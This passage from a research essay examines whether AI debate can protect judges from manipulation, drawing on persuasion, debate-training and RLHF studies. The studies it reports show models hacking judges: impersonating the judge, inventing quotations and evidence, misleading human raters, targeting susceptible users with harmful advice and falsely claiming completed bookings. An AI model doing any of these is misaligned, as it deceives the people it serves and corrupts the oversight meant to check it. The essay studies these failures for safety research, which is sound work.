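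The evidence that models persuade by exploiting what they know about each person, a common worry, is weaker than it first looked. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. In September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* because of a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant (*P* = 0.07). Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring added less than half a point on average. But most of the details in these studies were things like age and party, and none were as personal as the official's drowned brother.

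A confident tone is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded quiz takers partly by expressing more conviction than people did. But in the 2026 comparison with experts, the models used fewer emphatic words than the humans and still won, so that study doesn't support confidence as a general explanation.

### How developers treat the risk

Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all mentioned manipulation or related risks in documents about their models. Google DeepMind has published findings from its experiments with people in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, which summarizes the model's abilities and risks, and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models.

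Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation is close to the bypassing-reason account, and they count manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is narrower, banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A developer testing a model before release has a practical reason to prefer the broader approach, because the model's behaviour is easier to observe at that stage than the harm it might do later.

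However, a test that counts the eight techniques would miss much of what a debater might do. It would probably catch "a decent official would be ashamed to hesitate" as an appeal to guilt, but the list doesn't cover the missing inspection report, the needless jargon or "99 chances in 100 that it holds". It also doesn't cover making too many claims to check, which seems to be the most effective method. The other half of the test measures whether people changed their minds. It would detect the effect of those claims but couldn't distinguish it from the effect of honest evidence.

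Training a model to refuse certain requests can greatly change how it affects people's beliefs. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in most conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory instead and lowered belief by 14 points. A debater that behaved like GPT-5.2 would be safer, but it would lose whenever it had to defend a wrong answer.

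### What carries over to debate

A debater has fewer words to work with than these models had. The unrestricted models in the 2026 experiments made about one checkable claim every 52 words, and the restricted ones about one every 29. At those rates, a debater with three 200-word turns, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment on debaters' beliefs, would make between 12 and 20 claims. An official would still have many claims to check, especially with two debaters. But word limits seem to remove part of a model's advantage, and they make a debater decide which claims matter.

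The judge also usually reads a debate without taking part in it. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the figures for conversations may overstate how much a debater could persuade a judge. The debates that Salvi and colleagues ran are a poor guide because the participants argued against GPT-4 themselves, and no third person decided who was right.

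It is less clear how much it helps a judge to expect both sides to be partial. Voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the model would try to persuade them, and it still persuaded some of them (Nature Asia, 2025). But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a study of economic misconceptions, found that ChatGPT changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model, and found that people were more critical of the arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. Experience may help more than a warning. As Liu and colleagues' quiz went on and quiz takers received both good and bad advice from Claude, it became less persuasive, while the human persuaders didn't.

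Becoming suspicious of everything doesn't necessarily make a judge better, though. In the misconceptions study, ChatGPT argued for the view that most academic economists hold, so the people who distrusted it were probably resisting the right answer.

These effects fade, which is reassuring for elections but not for debate. If the official is persuaded on Monday and has doubts by the following autumn, the debater has already been rewarded and the residents have moved or stayed.

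Corrections are more promising. After the model without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy, Costello and colleagues told people that it had misled them, then used a second conversation to rebut its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. An opponent in a debate would have a harder job, because the researchers vouched for the correction and the first model could not reply.

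## Whether an opponent's reply cancels out manipulation

A debater has nobody to vouch for its corrections, and the judge knows that it wants to win. For its reply to cancel out a manipulative move, four things have to happen:

1. The opponent notices the move.
2. The opponent can explain what is wrong with it in the space available.
3. The judge understands the explanation.
4. The judge discounts the move by about the right amount.

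If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole reply works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). At 80% per step, it works about 41% of the time. So the 2018 premise that lies are easier to refute than to tell holds only if every step is quite reliable.

### Noticing the move

Michael and colleagues show most clearly where these steps fail. Their debaters read a science fiction story and argued over a question about it, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates between people. The researchers tagged each mistaken verdict with one or more causes. The last column below gives the step that each cause fits best.

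| What went wrong | Share of mistaken verdicts | Step |
|---|---|---|
| The debater with the right answer didn't use important evidence | 46% | Noticing |
| That debater didn't respond to the other side | 21% | Noticing or explaining |
| The debate was hard to follow | 4% | Explaining |
| The judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 38% | Understanding |
| The judge stopped the debate after one round | 25% | No time for a reply |
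| The other debater played to a false intuition | 29% | Discounting |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | Discounting |

Only about 25 verdicts were wrong, so 8% is two debates. That figure may also be too low, because someone reading a transcript can see that a debater overlooked a passage but can't easily see that the judge leaned towards the more fluent speaker.

The most common failure was that the debater with the right answer missed something. Michael and colleagues find this encouraging because more skilled debaters should miss less, but they add that the dishonest debater would also become more skilled.

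An opponent may also notice a trick and not reply to it, because it wants votes too. Suppose the debater in the dam case praises the official's independence of mind and gains one vote out of eight. If the opponent could use its 200 words either to point out the flattery and win that vote back, or to present a new fact about the dam and win two votes, it does better to ignore the flattery. It could also flatter the official itself. The two compliments might then cancel out in the vote, though the official would have learned nothing from either.

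### Explaining it briefly

Some tricks take one sentence to answer. If a debater says there are "99 chances in 100" that the dam holds, the opponent can reply that the threshold is 199 in 200. A list of 37 claims is much harder to answer, because showing that a claim is false usually takes more words than making it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses a more serious version of this, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can easily build an argument whose flaw would take an honest opponent an unmanageable amount of computation to find. For example, a debater might split a calculation of the water pressure inside the dam into hundreds of steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong, which looks to the official like having no answer.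 The paper proposes a new form of debate to reduce the problem.

Extra turns might help with long arguments, but the evidence is mixed. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve programming and visual logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker judge decide whether the solution was correct. In the pairings where the critic helped, judges reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the whole exchange 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found more benefit from a longer exchange in their 2026 experiment. When the model that wrote the solution could answer its critic, a weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been without that extra turn.

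One possible reason for the difference is that Kenton and colleagues' critic was learning to win, so it had an incentive to attack even correct solutions. The critic in the other experiment could agree with a solution instead. If a critic attacks every solution, someone needs to answer its criticism too.

### Getting the judge to check

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, where the model only defends its own solution, and scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong solutions. The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models they tested, though a simpler prompt cut one of these gains to 7. Most of the improvement came from judges recognising wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference.

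For a pairing to succeed, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the criticism as a claim to check. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairings tended to summarise what the critic had said. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, checked the work itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. A reply can therefore make a judge less careful, perhaps because the checking seems to have been done already. Both unsuccessful pairings lacked a better critic and a judge that checked the criticism, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

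Human judges have a simpler version of this problem. In a third of the mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to challenge the judge's final reasoning. Requiring one more round before the verdict would give them that chance.

### Discounting the move: the detective stories

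*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges resist rhetorical tricks when they hear both sides. A different team ran the quiz experiment. This study used four short detective stories with known culprits. In one, somebody steals a diamond necklace at a party. The culprit's pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, but a retired colonel with large coat pockets also looks suspicious.

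For each story, one model argued that the culprit was guilty and another accused an innocent suspect. Both described the scene, made their accusation and then gave a rebuttal, and neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps returning to the facts it stated at the start, so that they frame everything else.
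- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic language that adds no information.
- **Length:** the debater uses more words than it needs and adds a further supporting reason.

They did this for the true side and the false side of every story, in two versions each. That gave 64 treated debates, plus four untreated ones. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct choice.

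The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often people chose the first speaker's suspect when the first speaker used a technique (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). The estimates for single techniques were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these was statistically significant alone, and there was no sign that they differed from each other. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that presentation sways judges, but it doesn't establish that any single technique, such as jargon, does.

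In the untreated debates, though, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker's suspect, slightly more than when the first speaker used a technique. All of the visible change came from debates in which the second speaker used one. This may be chance, since only 72 people read an untreated debate, or the first speaker may have had little left to gain.

Liu and colleagues tried every treated debate on six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the treated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on a model, and the average piece of jargon would probably have a smaller effect. But this selection makes the experiment more relevant to training, which also keeps whatever has moved a judge.

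Second, the researchers left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the rebuttal answered the original argument and the opponent had no chance to notice or explain the trick. The experiment shows that hearing an opposing case isn't enough to make judges discount a trick on their own, but not whether they would have discounted it if the opponent had pointed it out. There was also no version without an opponent, so we can't tell whether the opposing case weakened the trick's effect at all.

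### What judges noticed

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked people whether they had noticed any biased argument. About 55% of those who read a treated debate said yes, but so did 49% of those who read an untreated one. Of the 297 people who read a treated debate, 30% correctly named the side that used the technique, and 11% also named the technique. The 30% is hardly better than guessing, since about 28% would have been right if everyone who reported bias had picked a side at random.

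People who correctly named the side that used the trick were less likely to have voted for that side (48%, against 63% of the others). This may mean that judges who see a trick can resist it. But the researchers asked people to name the side after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be readier to call its arguments biased. That could explain much of the gap, since the 30% is close to guesswork.

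Spotting the technique also didn't make people more accurate. People who correctly named the side using it identified the culprit 52.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the others. This makes sense, because the true side used the technique in half of the treated debates, so a judge who turns against a debater for using jargon will sometimes turn against the right answer. In the dam debate, an official who notices the appeal to shame should ignore it and go back to the risk figure. Voting no to punish the debater would be a mistake, because the risk is above the threshold.

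If nearly half of judges see bias in an ordinary debate, a debater could also gain votes by accusing an honest opponent of manipulation. Michael and colleagues saw a similar tactic work with accusations of lying. Judges in their debates usually turned sharply against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, and the dishonest side sometimes won by persuading the judge that the honest side had lied.

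No characteristic of the judges reliably protected them from manipulation. Experience of debating or judging debates didn't help, nor did familiarity with the technique used. More confident judges were, if anything, slightly more likely to side with the debater who used it. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict, such as the heel marks, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave reasons. That gap may partly reflect differences between the stories, since some had clearer physical evidence than others. Judges who cited physical evidence also sided with the debater who used the technique about as often as the rest did.

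Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the untreated debates the gap was even wider, at 75% and 32%. However, each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so this compares two stories with two others. If the first pair simply had easier clues, the results would look the same. People may well favour the first speaker, but four stories can't settle it. (In the earlier experiment on debaters' beliefs, Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly favoured the second.)

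The judges identified the culprit only about 51% of the time, with or without a technique in the debate. The cases were hard because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers found most suspicious. Style probably influences judges most when the evidence leaves them undecided. It might matter much less in debates that help them find the answer.

### Evidence that debate helps

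Several experiments have found that people judge better after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used disputed claims about COVID-19, on which people often have strong opinions. Carro and colleagues asked about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. The table gives human judges' accuracy afterwards and, where the researchers measured it, beforehand.

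| Experiment | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the two older experiments, the judges couldn't read the story, so much of an opponent's value came from supplying passages the other side had left out. Debate is well suited to a problem seen in the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, where 52% of mistaken verdicts involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

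Khan and colleagues also tested whether persuasiveness itself misleads judges. They had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive. As this selection made the arguments more persuasive, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with consultants, who argue without an opponent. This is some of the most direct support for the 2018 premise.

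But the rules of that experiment blocked several kinds of manipulation. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only the ones that matched. Debaters had 150 words per turn, which left little room to win by length. Model judges read each debate twice, with the speakers in opposite orders. The rules therefore mostly controlled for two of the things that Liu and colleagues found had swayed people, or may have.

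Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical. Debate helped the mainstream group mainly by keeping them from abandoning correct answers. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, debate also did better than consultancy, but by a smaller margin that could be due to chance. The debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and hardly ever on empathy, rapport or stories, so we can learn little from the experiment about how judges would cope with debaters who used those tactics.

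Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. They chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Debate significantly raised accuracy and consultancy didn't. But the debate group started below 50% on questions with two possible answers, so random guessing alone could have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, which is better than guessing but not high.

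The same debates had mixed effects on model judges with no assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Many of these models probably knew the facts already, so the debaters had more opportunities to mislead than to inform them.

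Seeing both sides may also work partly by making people more doubtful in general. This helps when the first answer is wrong, but it doesn't help a judge work out which answers to doubt. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time, and let them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This half deferred to the model less and did better when it was wrong, but wasn't significantly more accurate overall.

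### How both findings can be true

Debate can make judges more accurate on average while manipulation still sways individual verdicts. Suppose officials judging many dams are right 60% of the time with a consultant and 75% of the time with a debate without tricks. Suppose also that a trick moves verdicts by nine percentage points towards the debater who uses it, close to the effect in the detective stories.

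| Who uses the trick | Officials who are right |
|---|---|
| Neither debater, or both equally | 75% |
| Only the debater with the right answer | 84% |
| Only the debater with the wrong answer | 66% |

If the two sides use the trick equally often, average accuracy stays at 75%, and an experimenter who measured only accuracy would see no sign of manipulation. If only the wrong side uses it, perhaps because it has fewer good arguments, officials are right 66% of the time. They still do better than with a consultant, so debate would pass the usual test.

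When a debater's reward is its share of the votes, a nine-point shift adds 0.09 to that reward, whether or not the dam is safe. Debate gives the debater with the right answer an advantage, but it can also reward both debaters for using the trick. An opponent removes that incentive only if its reply reliably reverses the shift.

An opponent's reply is more likely to cancel out some moves than others. An opponent can answer the missing report and the claim of "99 chances in 100 that it holds" with facts that the official can check, and the experiments with hidden stories suggest that opponents are fairly good at supplying such answers. Jargon is easy to translate, though the impression of expertise may remain. An opponent can point out flattery or shame but has no fact to put in its place. None of these experiments isolated flattery or shame and let an opponent answer it, so it is only a prediction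 that replies would work less well against those moves.

### Using more than one judge

If single judges are easy to sway, developers could use several. Carro and colleagues regrouped their participants' answers to see how small panels would have voted. Under majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave the best results, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, as 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% were right after it.

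Discussion between model judges was sometimes harmful. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to switch as one in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%). When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges gave in and accuracy fell. Judges with the right answer seemed to give in more often than judges with the wrong one, though the difference may be due to chance. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that discussion among models can go wrong because a judge with a dominant tone wins the others over with a bad argument, or because an early argument becomes the one that everybody discusses.

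Voting averages out mistakes that judges make independently, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share and can make them worse. If seven judges decide independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority will be right about 61% of the time. If a trick lowers each judge's accuracy to 46%, the majority will be right only 41% of the time. The trick lowers each judge's accuracy by nine points but the majority's by 20, which gives the debater more incentive to use it.

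Confidence weighting has a similar weakness. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But in the detective stories, where part of the aim was to exploit the judge, the most confident people were right less than half the time. If a trick makes judges both wrong and confident, weighting their judgments by confidence increases the trick's effect.

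## What training a debater to win does to its arguments

In the detective stories, researchers deliberately put rhetorical tricks into the debates. Other experiments have trained models to win a judge's approval in several settings and looked at how their arguments changed. In most of these experiments, including debates, the models developed tricks without being asked to, although having an opponent seems to prevent some of the worst ones.

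### How a trick becomes a habit

In each of many training rounds, the model writes several versions of a speech, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the versions that scored above average more likely.

Suppose a model writes four closing speeches for the dam debate. Three each get four of the judge's eight votes, for a reward of 0.5. The fourth adds a compliment to the official and gets six votes, for a reward of 0.75. The average reward is about 0.56, so the algorithm makes the fourth speech slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely. The extra votes may have been luck, but if compliments usually raise the score, they will become common over thousands of debates.

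A compliment also has an advantage over a sound argument because a debater can reuse it on almost any question. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 2026 experiment in which they trained models on only a fifth of their mathematics problems. A model rewarded for correct answers earned much less reward on new problems than on its training problems, but the gap was far smaller for a model rewarded by a judge. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

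### Judge hacking and manipulation

Judge hacking can involve manipulation, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a model judge tends to accept any solution that contains a remark written as if by the judge. A debater that learns to add such remarks has hacked the judge, but it's hard to say that it has wronged anyone. The reward is still corrupted, just as it would be if the debater had flattered a human judge, because it now trains the debater to do something other than find right answers.

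Judge hacking is a pattern over many verdicts in which debaters win more often without being right more often. Manipulation can also occur without judge hacking, as when a debater shames the judge into the right verdict.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) makes a related distinction between exploiting an automatic score and misleading people. It mentions a model that learned to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality by writing barely readable summaries. Anyone who looked at those summaries could reject them, but developers lose that safeguard if a model learns to mislead the people who check its work.

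When researchers know the right answers, they can measure judge hacking directly. Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts are always right and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. Here is an invented example with 100 solutions, of which 70 are right:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions the judge accepts | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
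| Wrong solutions the judge accepts | 6 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Share accepted (the reward) | 69% | 93% |
| Share that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Someone who saw only the reward would think that the model had improved a great deal.

### Training with and without a critic

The problems in the 2026 experiment resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The model in training was of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

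Kenton and colleagues compared three sources of reward. In the first, the judge read a solution and voted on whether its final answer was right. In the second, the same model also acted as a critic, and the judge read both the solution and the critique. The third used the true answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge's reward could achieve.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
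|---|---|
| Judge, solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge, solution and critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the other two, or about 45%. The gain is modest, and the ceiling comes from a single training run.

The results after the peak matter more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so need a method that is safe to leave running. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Slower learning may partly explain why the judge stayed reliable for longer, though, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debates to keep training stable.

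The solver that faced no critic learned blatant tricks, such as writing commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic didn't learn these tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

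### What the critic learned

The researchers instructed the critic to be an "honest broker" and to confirm any solution that was right. Early in training it often did, but confirming a right solution earned almost no reward, and by late training it rarely did so. The researchers also tried telling the critic to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution, and it ended up behaving the same way.

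Some of the critic's objections were good, such as pointing out a step that the solver had skipped. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether the numbers were meant to be real or complex. Quibbles rarely won a majority, but even one vote out of eight earned the critic 0.125 instead of nothing.

Instructions to mislead had just as little lasting effect on the solver. When Kenton and colleagues told it to give wrong answers, it did so at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because right answers won more votes. But a critic told to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge kept believing it, so the reward gave the critic no reason to stop.

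The weakened judge had no private reasoning and had to answer in under fifty words. Even critics given the ordinary instructions bluffed against it. They made up quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and wrote their claims in capital letters. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and made accusations. Yet the judge then seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics, and the solver's answers improved. Allowing a reply can apparently make verdicts more accurate even though it makes the debate more hostile.

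How much the critic's behaviour matters depends on whether the critic is used after training. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and say the method can be working correctly even if the critic lies. (A real attorney who lied to the court would breach the duty of candour.) On this view, the critic's lies do no harm as long as the solver learns to write solutions that hold up against them.

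The solver and the critic are the same model with different instructions, so if the model learns to invent quotations as a critic, it might also invent them when someone asks it for advice. The experiment didn't test this. Training two separate models would reduce the risk but double the memory needed.

### Word limits

In preliminary runs the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and because the judge favoured length, it won almost every debate. The solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then told the critic to stay within a word limit and reduced its reward if it went over. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept training stable. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy held up.

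Kenton and colleagues conclude that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Their 150-word limit on the critic restricts honest explanations as much as padding, and a critic may need more words to explain a subtle error clearly. The limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses, since the critic still used emphasis and quibbles within it.

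Another of their tests suggests that the truth isn't easy to argue for. If it were, longer critiques might be safe. They used the true answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whichever side that was. The critic improved only slowly. A critic trained just to classify solutions as right or wrong did learn the task, so the hard part seems to be persuading the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to sway.

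### When most solutions are already right

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment that used easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In one version, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer respond.

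This probably happened because the critic had too little to criticise. According to Kenton and colleagues, the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the other team limited how long it could reason. If a solver is right 95 times out of 100, an honest critic can win only five debates, and winning more requires making things up. If the solver is right 70 times out of 100, there are 30 real errors to find, and looking for them is a much better use of the critic's training.

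A solver can improve even while spurious criticism fools the judge, because training compares different solutions to the same problem. If the criticism cuts the average reward to 0.3 for right solutions and 0.1 for wrong ones, right solutions still earn more, so the solver still learns to produce them. The danger is that the two averages could become equal, and training would then no longer favor right solutions.

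This also means debate training could fail on a question like the factual one about the dam if the model already knows the answer, because the side that has to attack a sound estimate would have no honest way to win.

It is unclear whether the critic needs to be trained. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic was no better than no critic. But they also cite an experiment where optimising the critic, by picking the best of many attempts to imitate training, added little.

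### An earlier result with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the first clear evidence that training debaters can help a judge. The researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to argue assigned answers in debates about hidden stories, like those that Michael and colleagues ran. They also trained the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts, partly because the ordinary version agreed with a consultant 72% of the time when it should have agreed half the time.

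Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a consultant to persuade the same judge didn't raise it. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant quoted fewer than before, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The researchers then showed both models' arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o. Versions of the debater that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98). For the consultant, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of what it had learned was specific to one judge, as one would expect from judge hacking.

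But the benefit doesn't seem to have come from the debaters' replies. The judge was right 75% of the time when it read side by side the speeches of two consultants who hadn't seen each other's, compared with 77% for debates. It also judged single-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as accurately as longer ones. An opponent may therefore improve training mostly by giving the judge something to compare with an empty speech, which is a weaker protection than the 2018 proposal described. Comparing speeches can show the judge that one lacks evidence, but not that a claim neither side disputes is false.

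### Training on human approval

Outside debate, RLHF usually rewards a model using an automated system that imitates people's ratings. Wen and colleagues tested how this affects the raters. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether the results were right, with more pay for correct judgments. The raters had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

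| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitation of people judging arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, imitation of general user preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. On the reading task, they learned to invent more convincing evidence, choose passages selectively, and argue consistently for wrong answers, whereas the untrained model sometimes contradicted itself. The trained models' programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the raters thought of. The raters put in about as much effort as before, or slightly more.

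The researchers didn't design any of the rewards to encourage this behavior. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards seem to be responsible. But the raters worked alone, and an opponent might have pointed out the invented evidence.

A model can learn which people are easier to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for advice about harmful habits, and some gave better ratings when the model encouraged the habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage those users while giving the rest good advice. Its private reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

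The researchers designed the users' reactions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice. It does show that a model can learn to target users when a small minority of them rewards it for doing so. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually know nothing about the people paid to rate them, which makes such targeting harder. But a debate judge who asks questions reveals more. If the official keeps asking about children, a debater can learn what frightens the official without being given a description.

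Removing bad examples from the training data had mixed results. In another setting, the model had learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed. After the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the first model stopped lying about bookings but began steering users away from making them.

### Competition without a reply

Competition alone does not keep a model honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over a simulated audience. The audience of 20 invented characters chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned from the winning messages. Harmful content, such as false product claims, became more common in nine out of ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

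The paper's percentages are relative increases, so they sound more alarming than the underlying rates. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the same task, the other model's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The rate of misleading sales pitches from one model rose by 14%, from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people preferred that model's pitches after training to its untrained ones 56% of the time, so its improvement wasn't limited to pleasing simulated customers.

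These models competed for the audience's preference, as advertisers do, and could not answer each other. A seller could invent a product feature without any risk that a competitor would quote the real product description.

### A prosecutor with no defence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured invented evidence more directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They had models prosecute historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence listed for each case. Another model played the juror and reported its belief in conviction after each of three speeches. There was no defence lawyer. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's belief.

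Against a stubborn juror who started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised this belief by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the models used over 25% more kinds of misleading or coercive strategy. Some of the "coercion" was mild, such as urging the juror to update their belief, so the invented claims are the stronger evidence.

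Logical appeals were associated with larger changes in belief, and so were misrepresentation and false information. Training rewarded persuasion whether the method was sound or deceptive, and inventing a fact may have been easier to learn than building a good argument from little evidence.

The prosecutors may not always have known that they were making things up. Wei and colleagues took invented claims from the speeches and asked the models whether they were true. Models trained for longer accepted more of them, especially when asked mid-trial, while still playing the prosecutor. A definition of manipulation that requires the speaker to know a claim is false would therefore exclude some of this behaviour, although the false claims mislead the juror either way.

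After training on trials, the models also invented more claims when they played a seller persuading someone to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. This is a reason to worry about a debate critic that shares its parameters with the solver. But selling and advising were also persuasion tasks here, so the result doesn't show that the same model would invent facts when it had nobody to persuade.

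### Questions with room for fear or pity

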